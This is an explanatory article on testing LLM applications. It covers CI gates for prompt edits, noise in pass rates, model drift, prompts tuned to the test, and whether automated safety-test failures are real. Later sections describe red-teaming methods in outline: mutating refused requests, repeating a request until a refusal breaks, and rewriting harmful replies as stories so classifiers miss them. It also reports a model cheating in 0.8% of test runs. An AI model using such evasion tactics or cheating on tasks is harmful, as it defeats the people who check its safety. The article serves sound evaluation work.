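To shorten replies, the shop's developer adds "Keep every message under 60 words" to the support prompt. The prompt is a file in the shop's code repository, so the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. A continuous integration (CI) service then runs automatic checks. In the example from Promptfoo's *Testing Prompts with GitHub Actions*, an edit to any file in the prompts folder starts a before-and-after comparison, and the tool posts the result on the pull request. An edit to the code that looks up orders would not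 start the comparison, even though that code supplies the delivery date for every refund decision.

When a run ends, the tool returns a number called an exit code to the CI service. Zero means success, and CI services normally treat any other number as a failure. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the tool returns 100 if the pass rate is below the threshold and 1 for any other error. The default threshold is 100%, so one failed case makes the run fail. Serbout's tool Quirx returns 0 for a pass, 1 for a failure and 2 for a warning, so a warning also blocks the change unless the developer adds a rule for code 2. muteval returns a nonzero code when the mutation score falls below a chosen minimum, 75% in its example. This check blocks changes that weaken the tests, but it doesn't measure whether the prompt is good.

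Langfuse, a platform for recording and evaluating LLM applications, announced a different design in May (Langfuse, 2026). In its *Experiments in CI/CD*, the developer writes a script that runs the cases, calculates a score and raises a `RegressionError` if the score is too low. The script can also compare each case with an approved baseline, which records the cases that passed in a run someone reviewed. If a new prompt fixes two refund cases but leaks an address in a third that used to pass, the pass rate goes up, and only the baseline comparison blocks the prompt.

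A gate also needs a rule for cases that produce no result. The sample script in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* divides the passes by the passes plus the failures, leaving out errors. If 77 cases pass, 3 fail and 20 time out, the pass rate is 77/80 = 96%, which is above the script's 95% threshold even though a fifth of the cases produced no result. Langfuse warns against this, and its baseline example stops if any case is missing, but its simplest example also averages only the available scores.

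### How often does the gate decide wrongly?

Suppose the shop's suite has grown to 100 cases, each case passes independently with probability p, and the gate requires 95 passes. The probability of exactly k passes is

P(k) = C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 100. If p is 0.95, the probabilities for 95 or more passes add up to 62%, so the gate blocks an unchanged prompt 38% of the time. If an edit lowers p to 0.92, they add up to 18%, and the gate releases the worse prompt in nearly one run out of five.

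This can also happen when some cases are less reliable than others. If 90 cases always pass and the other ten pass half the time, the average is still 95 passes, and the gate still blocks an unchanged prompt 38% of the time. Promptfoo's default threshold of 100% is much stricter. Even if every case passes with probability 0.99, all 100 pass in only 37% of runs.

The developer can repeat each case, allow a tolerance band below the usual pass rate, or run the old prompt alongside the new one:

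| Gate | Blocks an unchanged prompt (true rate 95%) | Releases a worse prompt (true rate 92%) |
|---|---|---|
| One run, at least 95% | 38% | 18% |
| One run, at least 92% | 6% | 59% |
| Three runs, at least 95% | 43% | 3% |
| Three runs, at least 93% | 5% | 30% |
| Ten runs, at least 93.5% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Three runs of each prompt, new one at most 3 points lower | 4% | 53% |

The threshold equals the prompt's true pass rate, so nearly half of all results will fall below it, and repeating the test doesn't by itself prevent these needless blocks. A tolerance band prevents most of the needless blocks but lets more bad changes through. Reducing both errors requires a tolerance band and many outputs.

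The paired comparison in the last row lets through more bad changes than a fixed threshold of 93% with three runs, because chance affects the old prompt's score too. But it can separate the effect of the edit from other changes. If the provider altered the model overnight and both prompts now pass 92% of cases, the new prompt would fail the fixed threshold even though the edit didn't cause the drop. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that random variation in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers can therefore make a paired comparison much more precise.

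A check that fails if any previously passing case now fails is especially sensitive to chance. If 95 cases passed in the baseline run and each has a 0.95 chance of passing again, an unchanged prompt passes the check less than 1% of the time. The check works only for cases that almost always pass.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested how well a single run shows which individual questions a newer model does worse on. They ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted a question as reliably worse if its pass rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was statistically significant. In the six comparisons where the newer model's average was higher, 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions were reliably worse. They then drew one run per question at random from each model. Across all nine comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong,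 but only 87 of those questions were reliably worse, and the single runs missed another 115 that were.

A newly failing case is therefore worth rerunning on both the old prompt and the new one. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a study of smaller models, recommends at least three samples per question, but three may be too few to show whether the new prompt made a particular case worse. If the torn-jacket case passes ten of ten fresh runs under the old prompt and six of ten under the new one, a Fisher exact test gives a p-value of 0.09, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

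Deployment gates catch large faults more easily than small ones. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested a gate on two sets of support tickets by removing key safety constraints from the prompt. The share of outputs that followed the policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate blocked both changes. It also blocked a subtler fault that lowered this share by only 2 points on one set. On 60 cases, that is about one extra failure, which an unchanged prompt could also produce.

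*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed more than 20 internal releases over four weeks and reports that no version that passed the gate led to a rollback in later runs. This is weak evidence, because the later runs applied the same criteria and would have missed any faults the gate had missed.

### Caching, retries and flaky tests

Promptfoo's cache can make a noisy test look stable. According to Promptfoo's *Caching*, it keeps outputs for 14 days by default, including those from repeats, so rerunning a test with five repeats returns the same five outputs. muteval skips its cache when a run repeats each mutant.

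Editing a prompt forces new calls to the model, but the old prompt's outputs may still come from the cache, so a before-and-after comparison can end up comparing today's outputs with last week's. If the provider changed the model in between, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the edit. Rerunning both versions with the cache off avoids this problem.

Automatic retries also hide variation. Retrying a call because the provider was busy is usually reasonable, and both Promptfoo and Serbout's Quirx do it, although the shop's customers may still face delays. But retrying a wrong answer changes what the gate measures. If the team reruns a failed gate up to twice and accepts any pass, the chance of blocking the unchanged 95% prompt falls from 38% to 6%, but the chance of releasing the 92% prompt rises from 18% to 45%.

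Retrying only the failed cases is worse. With up to two retries per case, a bot that is right 80% of the time passes 99.2% of cases (1 − 0.2³) and clears the 95% gate almost every time. Promptfoo's option to rerun only failed cases is useful for debugging, but replacing the original failures with the new passes inflates the score.

Programmers call a test flaky if it gives inconsistent results under the same conditions. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) cites a report from Google that flaky tests caused 3.5% of its CI runs to fail. In ordinary software, the fault is often in the test, for example because it doesn't wait long enough for a page to load. In an LLM application, the test may be fine while the bot's answers vary. If the shop deletes the ten cases that pass half the time, the remaining 90 pass on every run, but customers in those ten situations still get a wrong answer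 half the time. It would be better to rerun each flaky case, check whether the bot's answers or the judge's verdicts vary, and record a pass rate.

### Why a pass expires

A pass applies to one combination of prompt, model, judge, retrieved data and test cases, and most of these can change without an edit to the prompt. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted model endpoints (the addresses applications send requests to) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes.

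Their method sends only the letter "x" and records the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly at random, so the method averages them over several requests and tests whether the averages have shifted. In experiments, it could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a 100-question algebra test. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects to many providers, returned log-probabilities. A shift also doesn't show whether the bot's refund decisions changed, so the shop would still need to rerun its suite.

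Some model names are aliases that a provider can point to a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

Developers can often pin a model by using a name that includes a date or version number. This stops the provider from switching the application to a newer release without notice, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the configuration behind a fixed name can still change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, and suggests a change in the provider's infrastructure as the cause. A single failure could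 also be sampling noise.

When the shop has to move to a new model version, its format rule needs particular attention. On IFBench, a test of exact instruction-following, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below under scoring that allowed small formatting differences. The strict result is more relevant to the shop because its software needs valid JSON.

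Changes in the shop's own data are easier to overlook. The test cases contain saved order records, so if the order system starts putting the day before the month in dates, the live bot may misread them while every saved case still passes. Customers' requests also change. Once the shop starts selling gift cards, people will ask for refunds on them, and the old suite has no such cases.

| Precaution | What it can prevent or reveal | What it can miss |
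|---|---|---|
| Pinned model version | Prevents a move to a newer model under the same name | Changes in serving software, shop data and customers |
| Scheduled rerun of the suite | Reveals changes in the model or judge that affect existing cases | New kinds of message, and live data that differs from the saved records |
| Production monitoring | Reveals failures on real messages and data | Failures that the judge overlooks |

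A scheduled rerun should make fresh model calls. It also needs a tolerance band for random variation in the score, though a daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise about 18 false alarms a year. If the score falls, the developer can have the judge regrade a set of saved outputs. A change in their scores suggests that the judge's grading has shifted; otherwise, the bot is the more likely cause.

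Production monitoring finds problems only after customers have received the replies, and there is usually no reference answer to check a reply against. Langfuse lets developers use the same model judge on test runs and live traffic. This makes the results easier to compare, but the judge's errors affect both.

The shop can also rerun its suite whenever it knows something has changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it after any change to the model, prompt or retrieval method, or after a major update to the documents.

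### Tuning the prompt to the gate

A developer whose prompt fails the gate will usually edit it and try again. If five drafts all have a true pass rate of 92%, each has an 18% chance of clearing the 95% gate, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.82⁵ = 63%. A draft that passes may therefore be no better than the ones that failed.

Automatic optimisers do this on a larger scale. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA, an optimiser in which a model reads records of an agent's work and the grader's comments, then rewrites the agent's prompts. GEPA learned from 24 tasks and used another 24, the validation tasks, to choose the best version of the prompts. Lumer and colleagues then tested that version on 500 held-out tasks, which shared no topics with the other two sets.

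The average reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation tasks and from 0.702 to 0.781 on the held-out tasks, a gain less than half as large. Nearly half of the words in the winning prompt were answers copied from the training tasks, but they earned no extra reward even on the questions they answered. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing among candidates on a small set of tasks with a noisy judge, rather than to the copied answers. This is the same problem as picking the one draft that happens to pass.

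In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) found a smaller gap with another optimiser. Across 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation cases and 5.2 on held-out ones. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, three got worse on the held-out cases. In a separate experiment, accuracy on the test cases was 95.3% when the optimiser received them as feedback and 73.4% when it couldn't see them.

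The shop should therefore keep some cases out of the everyday gate and use them only for occasional checks. It should hold out whole situations, not rewordings of cases already in the gate. It should also keep the results for individual held-out cases from the developers who edit the prompt. Langfuse's GitHub integration can post each case's output and scores on the pull request, where the developer will read them and may edit the prompt to fix the failures. Once a developer has done that, those cases are part of the tuning set, and the shop needs new held-out ones.

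### When past failures join the suite

If a customer complains about a wrong refund, the developer should add that situation to the test suite so that the suite catches the fault if a later edit brings it back. However, the overall pass rate is then no longer comparable with earlier ones.

Suppose the January prompt passed 95 of 100 cases. By June, the shop has added 25 cases from complaints. The June prompt passes 95 of the original cases and 15 of the new ones, so its pass rate is 110/125 = 88%. The bot looks worse, although it does just as well on the original cases. A fixed 95% gate would now block nearly every change, which might tempt the team to lower the threshold or delete the difficult cases. If the developer gets all 25 new cases to pass, the rate rises to 120/125 = 96%, but that doesn't mean 96% of customers get a correct answer, because the shop chose the new cases from the bot's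 failures.

Langfuse recommends storing the versions of the cases and the grader with the baseline, and reviewing a new baseline whenever either changes. The shop can also report results on the original 100 cases separately and rerun the January prompt on all 125, using the current model and judge. If that prompt now passes 105 cases, the fair comparison is a pass rate of 84% for the January prompt and 88% for the June prompt.

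## When an automated test reports a safety failure, is the failure real?

A failed safety test can block a release or end up in a published failure rate, so the developer needs to know whether the model misbehaved. This is harder to tell when the prompt has been mutated, because the mutation may have turned a request the model should refuse into one it should answer. The judge may also have misread the reply. In a 2026 study of two models, people confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that automatic judges had reported.

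### How LEST turned safety claims into tests

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) presents LEST, a tool that tests developers' claims about their own models. The claims come from system cards, which developers publish with their models to describe how the models behave and how they were tested. Three researchers identified 56 safety claims in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, covering mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and bias.

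The tests used 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. LEST altered these with seven operators. Three change single words, by substituting a synonym, adding an adjective or adverb, or deleting one. Two switch a request between the first and third person. One paraphrases the whole request with a small model, and the last replaces the social group mentioned in the request with another. LEST picks operators at random and often alters a prompt that it has already altered.

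Each mutant then had to pass four filters: a grammar check, a limit on perplexity, a minimum embedding similarity to the original, and a limit on character overlap, which removes near-copies. The similarity filter did not apply to swaps of social groups. A stricter selection, starting with the most heavily mutated prompts, left 1,836 mutants.

Both models ran without a system prompt and replied to the original requests and their mutants. Three trained classifiers (WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and GuardReasoner) labelled every reply as a refusal or as compliance, and the majority label counted. LEST raised an alarm when a model had refused the original request but complied with a mutant. Three researchers read all 312 alarms and decided whether the mutant still had the original harmful intent. Unless that intent was clearly gone, they also decided whether the model had really complied.

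| What the reviewers decided | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The mutant had lost the original intent | 159 | 51.0% |
| No agreement on whether it had | 18 | 5.8% |
| The intent survived or was unclear, but the model did not comply | 94 | 30.1% |
| The intent survived or was unclear, and so was the model's compliance | 22 | 7.1% |
| The intent survived and the model complied | 19 | 6.1% |

A mutant could raise an alarm only if the model had refused the original prompt, which left 3,417 eligible runs across the two models. The failure rate was 9.1% (312/3,417) based on the automatic labels, but 0.56% (19/3,417) when counting only confirmed failures.

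The reviewers left 40 alarms unsettled. If all 40 were real, there would be 59 real failures in total, or 19% of the alarms and 1.7% of the runs. The reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.557.

They also did not assess the replies to the 159 mutants that had lost the original intent. If a mutation turned one harmful request into another and the model complied, the 19 would not include that failure. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows how such a mismatch can arise. It tested judges on answers that should have followed a set of source passages, but its automatic label recorded only whether an answer had adopted one planted false claim. People reviewed 25 answers that the judge had flagged even though they avoided that claim. In 22, the judge had found a different, genuine error, and none of the 25 was clearly a false alarm.

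### Why faulty mutants collect among the alarms

Moshood and colleagues also reviewed a sample of 150 mutants, chosen whether or not they had raised alarms. Of these, 134 (89.3%) kept the harmful intent of the original, compared with only 88 (28.2%) of the mutants behind the 312 alarms.

A reported safety failure may not be real if the rewording changed the request itself. Suppose a test asks a shop's bot to read out the card number on file, and the bot refuses. An operator then changes "card number" to "order number", and the bot answers. The tool reports that a rewording broke the refusal, but the bot was right to refuse the first request and answer the second.

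Suppose the developer runs 1,000 mutants, of which 900 still ask for the card number and 100 have become harmless. The bot wrongly answers 1% of the 900 and correctly answers 80% of the 100. Even if the judge classifies every reply correctly as an answer or a refusal, it will raise 9 + 80 = 89 alarms, and only about 10% of them will be real. As the bot gets better at refusing requests for the card number, a larger share of the alarms will come from harmless mutants.

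The LEST figures fit this pattern. If the share from the sample of 150 holds for all 3,417 runs, about 3,050 runs used mutants that kept the original intent, and these produced 88 alarms, a rate of about 3%. The other 365 or so runs produced at least 159 alarms, a rate of about 44%.

A tool's average quality is therefore weak evidence about the mutants that fail. Even if the shop's mutants matched the 96% that Habba and colleagues measured for their paraphrases, and the other 40 in 1,000 were harmless, the developer would still get about 42 alarms, and fewer than one in four would be real.

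Rerunning the test doesn't show whether a failure is real, because a model will usually answer a harmless request every time. Moshood and colleagues took the mutated prompts that had raised alarms and ran each one four more times, and the classifiers labelled about 80% of the new replies as compliance. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, the most common cause of a false alarm was a mutation that changed the input too much or too little, such as a typo that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Of those false alarms, 46% recurred in all ten runs, more than twice the share of genuine failures that did.

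How many alarms are false also depends on the mutation and the task. *LLMORPH* (2026), a later summary of the same project, puts the range at 0% to 70%. The LEST results differ just as much between topics:

| Topic | Eligible runs | Alarms | Confirmed | Reported failure rate | Confirmed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1,225 | 209 | 5 | 17.1% | 0.4% |
| Harmful and violent content | 1,244 | 43 | 13 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
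| Mental health and self-harm | 948 | 60 | 1 | 6.3% | 0.1% |

Reviewers confirmed more failures on harmful and violent content than on bias, although the alarms make bias look like the models' worst topic by far. A difference in filtering may explain part of this mismatch. Moshood and colleagues used WildGuard to remove mutants that no longer looked harmful from the other two topics, but they skipped this step for bias because WildGuard had wrongly classed some harmful bias requests as harmless. With only 19 confirmed failures, the true order of the topics is uncertain, but the overall confirmation rate of 6.1% is not a reliable estimate for any single topic.

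### How much can 19 failures show?

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original requests, and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Testing only those requests would have missed the 19 confirmed failures, which came from 11 of the 167 eligible pairings of a model with an original request. Moshood and colleagues found that the failures contradicted 6 of the 9 system card claims that this kind of test could check.

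That result rests on very few replies. The researchers matched each claim only with requests on the same topic, and counted a failure only against claims about the model that produced it. Claude had one confirmed failure on mental health, so that single reply must have contradicted all four of the contradicted claims on that topic. Its one confirmed failure on bias contradicted a fifth claim, but its six confirmed failures on harmful and violent content contradicted neither of the two claims tested on that topic. The count of contradicted claims therefore depends heavily on how broad the claims are and how the researchers matched them to requests.

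The contradicted claim about bias shows how much interpretation this can involve. The claim is that Claude's tendency to abstain on a question-answering benchmark "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues count a reply that listed offensive terms as a counterexample, although the request did not come from that benchmark. The reply was a real failure, and Claude repeated it in all four reruns, but Anthropic could reasonably answer that the claim covered only the benchmark.

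A single counterexample disproves a claim that a model always refuses something, but not a claim that it refuses 99% of the time. Some claims even predict occasional failures. One in the study is that models will sometimes comply with extreme attempts at misuse, so compliance would support it.

Only 29 of the 56 claims could be tested by sending prompts to the model. Of the other 27, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders cannot reproduce, 6 concerned one component on its own, and no prompt could objectively settle the remaining 3. SORRY-Bench had a suitable request for 17 of the 29 testable claims. A refusal was the right thing to check for 11 of the 29, and SORRY-Bench had a suitable request for 9 of those 11. The researchers' agreement on which claims a refusal can test was modest, with a kappa of 0.457.

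Moshood and colleagues label three claims "no counterexample observed" rather than calling them verified. Developers could use the same wording in their own test reports.

### Can a second judge sort the alarms?

Reading 312 replies takes time, so a developer might prefer to send each flagged reply to another judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this works. The researchers collected four open models' replies to 100 harmful requests, sent both plainly and with four methods of attack. They used a classifier called StrongREJECT to pick out the replies that looked harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of four other judges.

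On a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, the judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful did not help much. Combining the judges also did not help much, because they often agreed on a wrong answer.

The paper concludes that judges in adversarial safety tests perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". But people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excludes most of the easy cases. Suppose a test produces 10,000 replies. A judge is right on 99.9% of the 9,000 that are plain refusals and 55% of the 1,000 that StrongREJECT flagged. Its accuracy over the whole test is about 95%, but labelling only the flagged replies would give 55%. The paper's result is therefore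 strong evidence about how well judges recheck flagged replies, but it does not give their accuracy over a whole test.

An error in the paper also makes StrongREJECT look more accurate than it probably was. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are probably right. People rated the replies from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 counting as harmless, and the paper reports that higher ratings were rarer. The two most common ratings out of five must cover at least 40% of the replies, so harmless replies cannot make up only 22%. StrongREJECT's alarms were therefore probably right about one time in five, rather than the four in five implied by the paper's percentages.

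Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The labellers counted a reply as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its content was wrong or useless. A judge that checks for usable harmful information could label the same reply differently without misreading it.

A second judge can reveal a problem with the first. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges that MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses to monitor its products. Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures, and a second judge did not confirm 94% of them. In one incident, an upgrade to a judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not changed.

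Rohlfs and colleagues reviewed the 4,002 alarms raised on 2,482 invented test cases and found that only 24 (0.6%) were real. They then rewrote the rubrics to fail only clear violations, chose a different model for some judges, and had many of the judges grade each output several times and raise an alarm only if every run failed it. With these changes, the judges raised 88 alarms, of which 43 (49%) were real. The team tuned the judges on the same cases, so the share would probably be lower on new ones. They also used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier alarms but read all the later ones, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

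A reported failure is more likely to be real when failures are common, as they were in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025). Safety experts checked a judge's verdicts on 270 replies and agreed with 94.4% of the failures it reported. By the experts' labels, about 195 of the replies (72%) were real failures, whereas the confirmed failure rate in the LEST study was 0.56%.

### Failures that raise no alarm

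Moshood and colleagues reviewed only the alarms, so they do not know how many failures the classifiers missed. The classifiers raised no alarm on 3,105 eligible runs. If 1% of those runs were real failures, the classifiers missed about 31 failures, more than the 19 that the review confirmed.

Misses can be common. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, experts found 26 misses and only 10 false alarms. The paper's 9.6% miss rate is a share of all 270 replies, but the misses were about 13% of the real failures. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, whichever grading prompt they used. Another judge did the opposite, so a developer can't assume that a judge's errors will be mostly misses or mostly false alarms.

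The style of a reply can hide a failure from a judge. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies and had a model rewrite them as bullet points, as news or as stories. People who labelled the rewritten replies agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. Four safety classifiers then graded both versions. The table shows the results for the storytelling style, which caused the most misses:

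| Classifier | Misses, original replies | Misses, as stories | False alarms, original replies | False alarms, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The test used only 50 harmful replies. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, which means it missed 12 more replies, and WildGuard missed 5 more. The exact sizes of these increases are uncertain with so few replies, but the same replies appear in both versions, so the style is the likely cause.

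A change of style can therefore make a model look safer. Suppose the HarmBench classifier grades a model's replies, 10% of which are harmful. Given the classifier's error rates on the original replies, the reported failure rate is 28.6%. If a new system prompt makes the model write stories but leaves it just as harmful, the reported rate falls to 19.0%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports near-chance results, but on the original 100 replies the HarmBench classifier was right 83% of the time and LLaMA Guard 3 92%. Half of those replies were harmful, as in the balanced subset, so the proportion of harmful replies can't explain the gap. The more likely reasons are that attacks produce stranger replies and that StrongREJECT had already removed the easy ones.

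Cutting false alarms can also cause misses. If one run of a judge detects a borderline failure 80% of the time, the chance that five independent runs all detect it is 0.8⁵ = 33%, so a rule that requires unanimity misses it two times out of three. Runs of the same judge are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Rohlfs and colleagues checked for misses with 570 severe failures that they invented to be unmistakable. The new settings caught all of them, but this result does not extend to borderline failures. Some judges had only 12 such cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

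### Reviewing alarms and passes together

Suppose the shop's developer runs 2,000 mutants of requests that the bot should refuse, and the judge flags 100 replies and passes 1,900. The reviewers should read all 100 flagged replies and a random sample of, say, 300 passed ones. The developer should mix the two groups and hide the judge's verdicts, since a reviewer who knows that the judge flagged a reply may read it less charitably.

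The reviewers should first compare each mutant with its original, without seeing the bot's reply, and decide whether the bot should still refuse. Then they should read the reply and decide whether it broke a rule. If the mutation changed the request's meaning, they should still record whether the reply was acceptable for the new request, because an unacceptable reply may be a real failure of another kind.

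At least two people should review each item independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and the developer should report any cases that remain unresolved. Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians checked medical replies. One labelled 88% of the replies in one set unsafe and 6% in another, often with nearly identical explanations, and the study excluded that physician's labels for the first set. Including some items with known answers would help catch such errors.

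If the reviewers confirm 12 of the 100 alarms and find one failure among the 300 passes they check, that one failure represents about 6.3 failures among all 1,900 passes (1,900/300). Adding the 12 confirmed alarms gives an estimated total of about 18 failures, or 0.9% of the 2,000 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of failures among the passes runs from 0.06% to 1.9%, so the total could be anywhere from 13 to 47. If a tenth of all the mutants have lost their meaning, the developer should also divide by 1,800 instead of 2,000.

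The developer can use the reviewers' time better by dividing the passes into groups. When several judges vote, as in LEST, the passes on which one judge dissented are a good place to look for misses. The reviewers can read a larger share of those, as long as the developer weights each group's result by the group's size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested a similar method for estimating how often models answer questions correctly. The method groups answers by the model's stated confidence, and people check some from each group. The confidence figures were unreliable, but the method still estimated overall accuracy with little bias.

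A random sample may contain too few failures to measure how many the judge misses. In the medical study, the physicians confirmed only about 15% of the failures the judge reported in a set of 120 replies, and found only eight unsafe replies overall. The researchers therefore built a second set with more failures. The judge caught all six replies that most physicians called unsafe, but the 95% interval for its detection rate was still 61% to 100%.

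If reviewers find no failures in n randomly chosen passes, the true share of failures among all the passes is probably below 3/n. For a sample of 300, that limit is 1%, so up to 19 of the shop's 1,900 passes could still be failures. In the LEST study, reviewers would have had to read about 490 of the 3,105 passes and find no failures to conclude that the classifiers had probably missed no more failures than the 19 they found.

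## What can a low failure rate say about a system's safety?

Suppose reviewers have corrected the judge's mistakes, and the shop's developer finds that 1% of adversarial requests got account data out of the bot. This figure is an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produced unwanted behaviour. Even if it is accurate for the test, it may be a poor guide to the bot's safety, because it depends on which requests the testers sent, how often they tried each one and what they counted as a success.

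### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate doctors take from a clinical trial to predict how other patients will do. Three choices determine what the rate estimates. The success criterion defines the unwanted behaviour, such as a message that contains any part of a customer's address. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how common each goal is. The conditions cover everything else, including the system's settings, what the attacker knows and how many tries they get.

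They argue that two rates can be compared if two conditions hold. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities. A trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Second, each test must measure its quantity accurately, so the requests must represent the goals and the judge must apply the success criterion correctly.

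Published comparisons often break the first rule, because "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals reached, not the share of attempts that worked. One study reported a rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an established one on the same model. The new method collected 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one, while the established method collected only one. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from these two figures which method is more effective.

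### How 1% becomes 63%

If each try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 1% and K = 100, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%. Both figures can describe the same bot. The shop might care about the 1% for customers who ask an awkward question once, and about the 63% for an attacker who can keep writing as often as they like.

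To test how much repeated tries matter, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, such as temperature, and collected 49 replies per request under each. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

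The average hides this because it does not show how success is spread over the requests. Suppose two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If instead each of the ten requests succeeds 20% of the time, the one-try rate is also 20%, but the rate after 49 tries is practically 100%. In the experiment, more random settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and a small chance on each try becomes a much larger one over 49 tries. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 20% does not indicate how current models would perform, but the arithmetic still applies to them.

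Simply repeating a request can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. The other study's best attack reached 88% with about as many tries, and many of its other attacks stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, a tester who reports an attack's best result from many tries should also report the best result from sending the unaltered request as many times.

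Small failure rates also add up when there is no attacker. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs in tests by the security startup Gray Swan, the lowest rate of any model. Gray Swan still recommends aiming for almost zero, because "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions". If an agent had 50 opportunities to cheat each day and took 0.8% of them, it would cheat at least once on about a third of days.

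The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a system never fails, the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies as failures, and the tester makes 100 tries at each goal. If the judge's errors are independent, about 63% of the goals will have at least one reported success, and the tester will report that as the attack success rate. Judges tend to repeat their errors on similar replies, which lowers the figure, but a tester who counts a goal as reached if any try succeeds should still have people confirm the successes.

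As with the two support prompts that differed in message length, a judge distorts a comparison if its error rates differ between systems, even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each one's replies, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This would happen if the judge caught 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly marked 30% of its acceptable replies as failures, while for the second system those rates were 76% and 16%. They also cite a study in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while a ChatGPT judge gave it a higher one (64% against 36%).

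### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the shop's developer makes 300 independent tries and finds no leaks. By the 3/n rule used for reviewed passes, the leak rate is probably below 1%. That limit is the rate at which a clean run has a 5% chance of occurring,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.99%. This 95% upper bound applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution under the same conditions.

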